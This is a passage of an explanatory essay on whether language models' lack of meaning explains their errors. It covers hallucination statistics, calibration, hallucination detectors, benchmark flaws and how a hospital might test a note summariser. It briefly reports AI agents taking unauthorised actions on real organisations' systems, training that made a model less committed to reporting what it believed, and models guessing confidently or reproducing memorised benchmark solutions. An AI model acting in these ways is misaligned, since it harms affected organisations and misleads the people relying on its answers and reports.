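where p is the internal belief that a statement is true, y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and r is the correlation between the two over many cases. A model whose claims follow its beliefs scores close to 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. Liang and colleagues concluded that the training hadn't confused the model about the facts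 so much as made it less committed to reporting them.

A lack of meaning can't easily explain this increase in indifference to truth. The model had learned from the same text in both conditions, and post-training doesn't remove any meaning a model has picked up. The reward was the difference between the conditions. Since indifference to truth can increase so much with training, it isn't simply a fixed property of systems that learn from text.

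### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers the main rival to the no-meaning explanation. They begin with an example in which they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

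They explain such errors by connecting two tasks, producing statements and judging them. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by picking a cut-off and counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a higher probability than that. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture of half real text, all of it true, and half randomly chosen falsehoods. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_judge is the share of the mixture that it misjudges, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. Calibration is the match between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right.

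A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 20% of the mixture and δ is close to zero, at least 39.7% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

The judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above the cut-off, 1/|E|, which is the chance of picking a given falsehood when drawing one at random. The model therefore produces the falsehoods the judge accepts at least as often as a random draw would. The judge can also reject real text. If it rejects 10% of real text, a well-calibrated model will also produce statements from below the cut-off about 10% of the time. The valid statements below the cut-off are too few, and each too improbable, to make up much of that 10%, so nearly all of it must be false. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the formula.

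Training a model to predict text tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much probability to everything above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to do that. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid errors, but it would predict text very badly.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the number of errors from the training data. Suppose a body of text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text hasn't given at all. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people about that often, and it will nearly always pick the wrong date. Their bound is

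err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training statements that give a fact found nowhere else, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training statements. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. If sr is 20% and there are 100 million statements about birthdays, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, minus δ. With 10,000 statements the third term alone is about 90%, so the bound is useless. They also prove that a well-calibrated learner can get close to the bound, so with enough data it isn't overly pessimistic. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages mention it.

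This argument doesn't depend on meaning. The word comes up once, in an aside about how context affects what people mean. The proof requires only that some statements count as valid and others as errors, and it also applies to models that don't predict one word at a time. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala doesn't even use a semantic notion of truth. In that version, a fact is whatever could appear in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

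The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If models state falsehoods because they lack contact with the world, developers should give them cameras, bodies or conversation partners. None of these would help a model give Kalai's birthday correctly. People have plenty of contact with the world, and they don't know the date either unless somebody has told them. A model needs the date itself, perhaps from a search engine, or an incentive to answer "I don't know".

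Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Nobody would say it understands its answers, so a system can lack meaning without stating falsehoods.

### Why models guess

That system avoids errors by refusing to guess, and post-training could teach a language model to do the same. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with only a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. The tenth benchmark gave "I don't know" some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a falsehood.

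They propose that test instructions include a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

In a blog post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that it had chosen to be hard:

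| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But there is no reason to think the newer model made a third as many mistakes because it had more access to meaning.

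Some testers already score models this way. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, a little over half. But it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it didn't get right.

### Objections to the statistical account

The account's claim about tests is less well supported than its theorem. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, but they don't test whether changing the scoring makes a model guess less. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training without waiting for public benchmarks to change. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested a commercial reason they may hesitate, arguing in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users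 would soon leave a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to, say, 30% of their questions.

The theorem is about models before post-training. Post-training often makes a model less calibrated, which raises δ and weakens the bound, so nobody can use the bound to calculate how often a current chatbot will be wrong. The figure for one-off facts applies only to facts that can't be inferred from others. It may fit birthdays, but it doesn't cover whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, which a model might work out from related facts.

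Kalai and colleagues mention another limitation of their framework that matters more to the no-meaning argument. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, their framework can't count this as an error, because it defines errors only by the words of the question and the reply. Bender and Koller would say that the model failed to recover the user's communicative intent. Their account of meaning at least describes what went wrong here, unlike the statistical account.

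A defender of Bender and Koller could add that DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew Kalai's birthday, and answered anyway, whereas a person who understood the request would have declined. This is a fair point about that model. A shortage of data about Kalai doesn't explain why it answered, but a reward for guessing might. If so, changing the reward should reduce the problem, and the newer OpenAI model's many abstentions suggest that it does.

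### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model can decline to guess at the right times only if something in it distinguishes guesses from better-founded answers. This gives another test of the claim that correct answers are random. If they were random, we couldn't predict which of a model's answers were right.

When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration worse. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before attempting it. This ability carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were less well calibrated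 there.

Post-training can undo some of a model's calibration. A chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint shows that after text prediction, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning, the stage that brought GPT-4 closer to what people wanted from it.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a method for free-form answers in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). They ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Then they calculate

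SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of each group c. If all ten answers say Paris, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly among five different cities, it is log 5, or about 1.6, and the model is probably making the answer up.

In tests, the method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for measuring only the variation in wording and 50% for guessing. But it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time, such as a misconception learned from thousands of web pages. It also uses a language model to group the answers by judging whether two answers entail each other, so it depends on a system trained on text being fairly good at recognising when two sentences mean the same thing.

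More recent methods use the model's internal activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes a long answer. For one Llama model, the probes scored 0.90 on the same kind of ranking test, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude does addition, also found part of a mechanism for declining to answer. Features that lead Claude to say it doesn't know were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. Claude would therefore answer a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, Claude said he was a chess player. Claude could presumably make the same mistake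 without intervention if it recognised a name but knew nothing else about the person.

These signals are far from perfect but much better than chance. Models often contain information about which of their answers are doubtful, but still state those answers confidently, much as Liang's shop assistant did.

### How often are the answers wrong?

Hicks and colleagues expected that connecting a chatbot to a search engine or database wouldn't solve the problem, because the model writes its queries and summaries the same way it writes everything else. In her lecture, Bender made a similar point about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. She compared the model's output to papier-mâché, and said that making it from good documents doesn't change what it is.

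Some evidence from 2024 suggests that retrieval reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that used retrieval. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, despite their makers' claims that they avoided hallucinations. GPT-4 without retrieval did so for 43%.

On short factual questions, search has since made a much larger difference. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on its own, while a version that could search the web answered 90% correctly. Searching gave the model facts it lacked, and it repeated most of them accurately. This couldn't have happened if its correct answers were unrelated to the documents in its prompt.

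Ordinary questions are harder to score. For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI checked the factual claims in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. It found a major factual error in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses in reasoning mode, compared with 22% for the earlier model o3. These are OpenAI's own figures, and another language model did most of the checking.

An outside study from the same year found much worse results. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters evaluate about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The journalists found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31%.

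Retrieval greatly reduces errors caused by missing facts, but models still make errors in reading and reporting what they find. Kalai and colleagues expect some errors from missing facts to remain too, because a model that gets no points for abstaining will still guess if its search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help with mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it received the word as a few chunks of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out and found the single D.

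### Long tasks

Small errors add up over a long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently, and one mistake spoils the result, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Few users would notice that difference in a short conversation, but it more than doubles the number of finished tasks.

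Steps usually aren't independent. A programming agent may repair code that fails a test, which makes long tasks easier than the calculation suggests. But it may also misread the instructions at the start and get every later step wrong.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured how models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% success rate at tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, and an 80% success rate at tasks that take 27 minutes. The 50% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

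For the same model, the figure of 4 hours and 49 minutes is closer to a measure of capability, while the 27-minute figure better reflects reliability, although a system that fails at one task in five is still too unreliable for many jobs.

Compounding errors can't fully explain the gap. If Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, and succeeded half the time on 289-minute tasks, its success rate on t-minute tasks would be 0.5^(t/289). It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, more than three times as long as METR's estimate. So it fails at short tasks more often than its results on long ones suggest. Some short tasks are probably hard for it for reasons that have little to do with their length, just as GPT-4 had trouble with one cipher but not another that takes a person the same effort.

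## What should someone deciding whether to rely on a model take from the argument?

Suppose a hospital is considering using a language model to summarize a patient's notes in half a page for the next doctor. This could save doctors a lot of writing, but a wrong dose in a summary could hurt someone, so the hospital needs to decide how far to rely on the summaries.

Bender would usually advise against relying on a model. She explained why in two lectures in late 2023, *ChatGP-why* and *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, the second for a children's hospital in Toronto. Her advice starts from the no-meaning argument, but it is mostly about the people who read the text. They can't help interpreting fluent writing as if somebody meant it, as A did with the octopus's messages. The fluency misleads them about what the system can do. In machine translation, for instance, readers assume that smoother output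 is more accurate, and blame the original author for the machine's mistakes.

Synthetic text can also enter a conversation with no one accountable for it. If a colleague writes that a patient has no allergies, the next doctor can ask her how she knows, and she will be in trouble if she made it up.

Bender suggests that a search chatbot is arguably more dangerous when it is 95% accurate than when it is 70% accurate. This could be true if people check the more accurate system less. Suppose, using invented catch rates, that users of the 70% system distrust it and catch 90% of its mistakes, while users of the 95% system catch only 20%. Out of 100 answers, users would miss 3 of the first system's 30 mistakes and 4 of the second system's 5. But with a 99% accurate system, they would miss at most one, even if nobody checked. So whether higher accuracy makes a system more dangerous depends on how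 much less people check as accuracy rises, and somebody would have to measure that.

### When does Bender accept synthetic text?

Bender considers synthetic text acceptable only if the use meets all of these criteria:

- Only the form of the text matters, or someone can check the content thoroughly and efficiently.
- The text's fluency and coherence won't mislead anyone.
- Someone can identify and filter out biased or hateful content.
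- The text doesn't need to be original.
- In medicine, someone protects the privacy of any data that goes into the system.
- The model's developers treated workers fairly and didn't steal data.

She adds conditions for using such systems safely. Developers should document the training data, and someone should test the software thoroughly for the intended use, in a version that won't change without users knowing. Readers should know that the text is synthetic, and a person or organisation should be accountable for it.

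In *ChatGP-why*, Bender lists a few uses that might meet her criteria, such as conversation practice for language learners, characters in games, and help with short emails. Even for these, she asks whether the benefits are worth the environmental and social costs. Her ratings of possible uses by medical staff are mostly worse:

| Use by medical staff | Can they verify accuracy? | Can they reduce bias? | Do they have time? |
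|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcription | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Discharge summaries | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Descriptions of test results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summaries of patient visits | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Machine translation | No | No | No |

Someone has to check a medical summary written by a model, because the content matters. A doctor can check a statement in the summary by finding it in the notes, but she has to read all the notes to notice that something is missing. If writing a summary takes her eight minutes and checking one properly takes six, the model saves her two minutes. She could skim the draft in one minute and save seven, but she would miss more mistakes.

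Bias is even harder to spot. Bender cites a 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues, who asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. Some questions were about since-debunked medical formulas that used a patient's race, such as one for kidney function. All four chatbots sometimes gave race-based answers. A doctor who reads one summary may see nothing wrong, even if the system describes one group's pain as less serious across thousands of them.

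Bender concludes that checking takes so much time and expertise that language models are almost never useful where the stakes are high. The argument that models lack meaning doesn't establish this. A medical student's summary also needs checking, even though the student understands what it means. How long the checking takes, and how many mistakes remain afterwards, depend on the particular model and the hospital ward using it.

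Her criterion also seems to assume that someone must check every text. But hospitals trust a blood analyser's results without checking each one, because staff regularly run samples with known values through the machine and see that it gets them right. A hospital could treat a summariser similarly if its error rate were low and stable enough, but it would first have to find that out.

### Judging the tools by trying them

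In March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led an influential 2023 paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), a summary by the Computer History Museum, which hosted the debate, Bubeck said that benchmarks don't show understanding and that people can only judge it by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes. He suggested they ask whether a chatbot had helped *them* understand more, and advised them to decide for themselves when to use these tools and whether they get value from them.

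In her opening statement, Bender said the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence, from data that nobody is hiding. In her closing remarks, she urged people to refuse synthetic text in education, healthcare and the law, where she thinks it is worse than nothing.

Borchmann would side with Bubeck, at least about Bender's standard. He argues that critics who apply theoretical criteria of meaning hinder useful analysis. He points out that nobody asks whether a calculator truly understands "1+2" before using it, or rejects a theorem prover's results because it doesn't grasp the philosophy behind its axioms.

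*When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, gives an example of judging a model by its work. The columnist had Claude modify a video game, and the game crashed when the player left some caves. Claude found a screenshot of the error message on the columnist's computer and fixed the crash. The column recommends predicting that Claude will do what a very smart, highly motivated person would do, at least for most tasks on a computer.

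This is a reasonable way to choose a tool for modifying a game, because playing the game tests the changes and the worst likely outcome is another crash. But a summary that omits an allergy looks just like a good one, and the doctor may never learn that it was wrong. The advice to expect what a smart person would do also helps least with mistakes that no smart person would make, such as decoding text shifted by 13 letters and then failing when the shift is 12.

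A few trials also can't reveal much about rare mistakes. If a model makes a serious error in one summary out of ten, a doctor who tries it on 20 patients has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no serious errors, and a higher chance if she might overlook some.

Borchmann is right that people needn't settle what a calculator understands before they use it. But they trust calculators because calculators have an extremely good record on sums that anyone can check. That is a reason to collect a similar record for a language model, and an afternoon of trying it out isn't enough to do that.

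### Do readers notice when a model is wrong?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

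Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. They measured calibration with

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

where each Bₘ is a group of answers that received similar confidence, N is the total number of answers, conf is the average confidence in the group, and acc is the share that was right. If half of all the answers received 90% confidence but only 60% of those were right, that group would add 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, to the error. The error was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were.

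People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

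In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence followed the wording, even though the researchers had prescribed it. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for Bender's claim that readers respond to how a text sounds.

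People's overconfidence in the models is weaker evidence than the fact that they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone who had seen a chatbot do better on ordinary questions would naturally overestimate it here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at spotting wrong answers, which is more likely because most of them didn't know the subjects. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

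A doctor summarising her own patient's visit knows far more than these participants did, and should catch more mistakes. But the next doctor, who has never met the patient, is in much the same position as the participants. All three models are now old, and newer ones may give readers better or worse cues.

The problem can also be reduced without giving a model any more access to meaning. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, presumably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

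### Why a high test score isn't enough

If readers can't judge a model by its text, they might look at test scores instead. One of the most popular programming tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. A model is given the existing code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the problems from a larger set in 2024, and had three software engineers review each one independently.

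In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the fault and still fail. In another, the tests covered three faults but the description mentioned only one.

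The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or the original programmers' fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of these, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

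The flawed tests lower models' scores, and the leaked solutions raise them. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A hospital's software department couldn't tell from a score near 80% how often a model would fix faults in the hospital's own code.

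OpenAI sells models and so has an interest in how people read these scores, but Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but has since audited that test too. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues more broadly that people infer the "capabilities" of language models from limited sets of test questions, and that these claims remain unsupported without a theory of how the system gets better results than chance. She made a similar point in the debate about the "whole wide world" outside any benchmark.

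She is right that a score on one set of questions needn't carry over to another. The taxi model scored almost perfectly on ordinary trips but not on detours. But demanding a theory first is too strict. Doctors could see what aspirin did for patients, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. A theory helps most when people want to use something in untested conditions. Where they can test it, they need a good sample of the cases they will meet.

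### A test for the medical summariser

A hospital could get such a sample from its own records. It should use recent, unpublished ones, since a model may have trained on public collections of anonymised records. It should also include confusing and incomplete records in the same proportion as they occur in practice.

Before anyone sees a summary, two doctors would independently list the facts it must contain. Markers would then count missing facts and invented facts separately. They should accept any wording that conveys the fact, or the hospital will repeat the `get_annotation` mistake. Doctors should write some of the summaries, without the markers knowing which, because doctors also leave things out. The hospital could also test Bender's claim that synthetic text is worse than nothing by having some doctors treat a simulated case with the summary and others with only the notes.

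The hospital should then change details in the records and run the model again. It could replace a common dose with an unusual but correct one, because models tend to drift towards likely text. It could change "no history of seizures" to "a history of seizures", much as Niven and Kao negated claims to remove the cues BERT relied on. It could also reorder the notes or add an irrelevant detail, such as a brother's illness that doesn't affect the case. If the model summarises the record properly, its summary will change when the relevant facts change and stay the same otherwise.

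Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that leaving out a minor detail costs 1 unit and leaving out an allergy costs 200, and that two models have these invented error rates:

| | Omits a minor detail | Omits an allergy | Average cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 |
| Model B | 3% | 1% | 0.03 + 2.00 = 2.03 |

Model B makes far fewer mistakes but does almost twice as much damage. A single accuracy score would favour the wrong model.

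When the model should decline to answer also depends on how much worse a wrong entry is than a blank. Some test records should lack something important, such as the result of a scan, so that the right entry is "no result recorded". If a wrong entry is 50 times as bad as a blank, which someone has to look up, the model should fill in the entry only when it has more than a 98% chance of being right. The hospital can measure how often the model leaves a blank, how often it should have, and how accurate the remaining entries are. Research on calibration suggests that models have some of the information they need to decide when to leave a blank, but not that a given product uses it well.

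Serious mistakes may be rare, so the test has to be large. If 1% of summaries omitted an allergy, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of those omissions. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 3,000 summaries with no omissions. If the supplier changes the model, those results no longer describe the product in use, which is why Bender's condition about a stable version matters.

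Finally, the hospital should test the doctors along with the model. In a simulation with no real patients at risk, it could plant known mistakes in some summaries and count how many the doctors catch on a normal working day. If the model gets 2% of summaries wrong and doctors catch half of those, 1% of summaries will reach the next doctor with a mistake. It would be worth repeating the test after six months, when the doctors have got used to the summaries being right.

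### Who answers for the summary?

No result from this test would make the model accountable. Even if it made fewer mistakes than the doctors, it couldn't explain to a patient's family why it left out the allergy, and a medical board couldn't take away its licence. On Bender's view, the model also had no communicative intent that anyone could ask about. Her argument helps most with the hospital's decision here, because it gives a reason to make a person responsible that still applies as models improve.

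The model's lack of communicative intent is not a reason for the hospital to reject it. A blood analyser has no communicative intent either, and the laboratory answers for its results. But a doctor can fairly answer only for summaries she has time to check. If she must sign 40 a day and can check five, her signature mainly protects the hospital. The hospital's managers and the supplier should then answer for the error rate, since they chose to let the other 35 through unchecked.

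Bender's argument also supports caution about describing chatbots in human terms, and Bubeck partly agreed with her on this. Eliza Strickland, who moderated their debate, mentioned an article about chatbot therapists that became "stressed" after hearing about people's traumas. Bender said that letting people believe there is a mind behind the chatbot leads them to make bad decisions. Bubeck said that treating chatbots as human isn't great, and that people need better words for what chatbots do.

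The hospital could have the summariser link each statement in a draft to the line of the record it came from, so that the doctor can check it. A draft that begins "I have carefully reviewed the patient's notes" encourages her to trust a review that may not have taken place. The hospital could compare the two formats by counting how many planted mistakes doctors catch with each.

### Does a lack of understanding make a model harmless?

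People sometimes find the no-meaning argument reassuring because they think a model that only predicts words can't do anything very dangerous. According to the column in The Argument, that description is false of today's chatbots, but if it were true, it would be grounds for dismissing warnings that AI systems might act against human interests.

Computer viruses have shut down hospitals without understanding anything, so a language model's lack of understanding doesn't show that it can't do serious harm. Bender doesn't infer that models are harmless either, and she lists the recruitment of extremists with synthetic text among their possible harms.

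Harm depends on what a system does and what it has access to. When software runs the commands a model writes, a command to delete a file deletes it whether or not the model grasps what "delete" means. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had taken unauthorised actions on real organisations' systems that year. This doesn't show that the agents understood what they were doing, but the affected organisations still had to deal with the damage.

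If the hospital's summariser can only show doctors drafts, a mistake harms a patient only when someone acts on it, but if it can also change prescriptions, its mistakes can harm patients directly. Before giving a model that kind of access, the hospital should run it on a copy of the records and count the changes nobody asked for.
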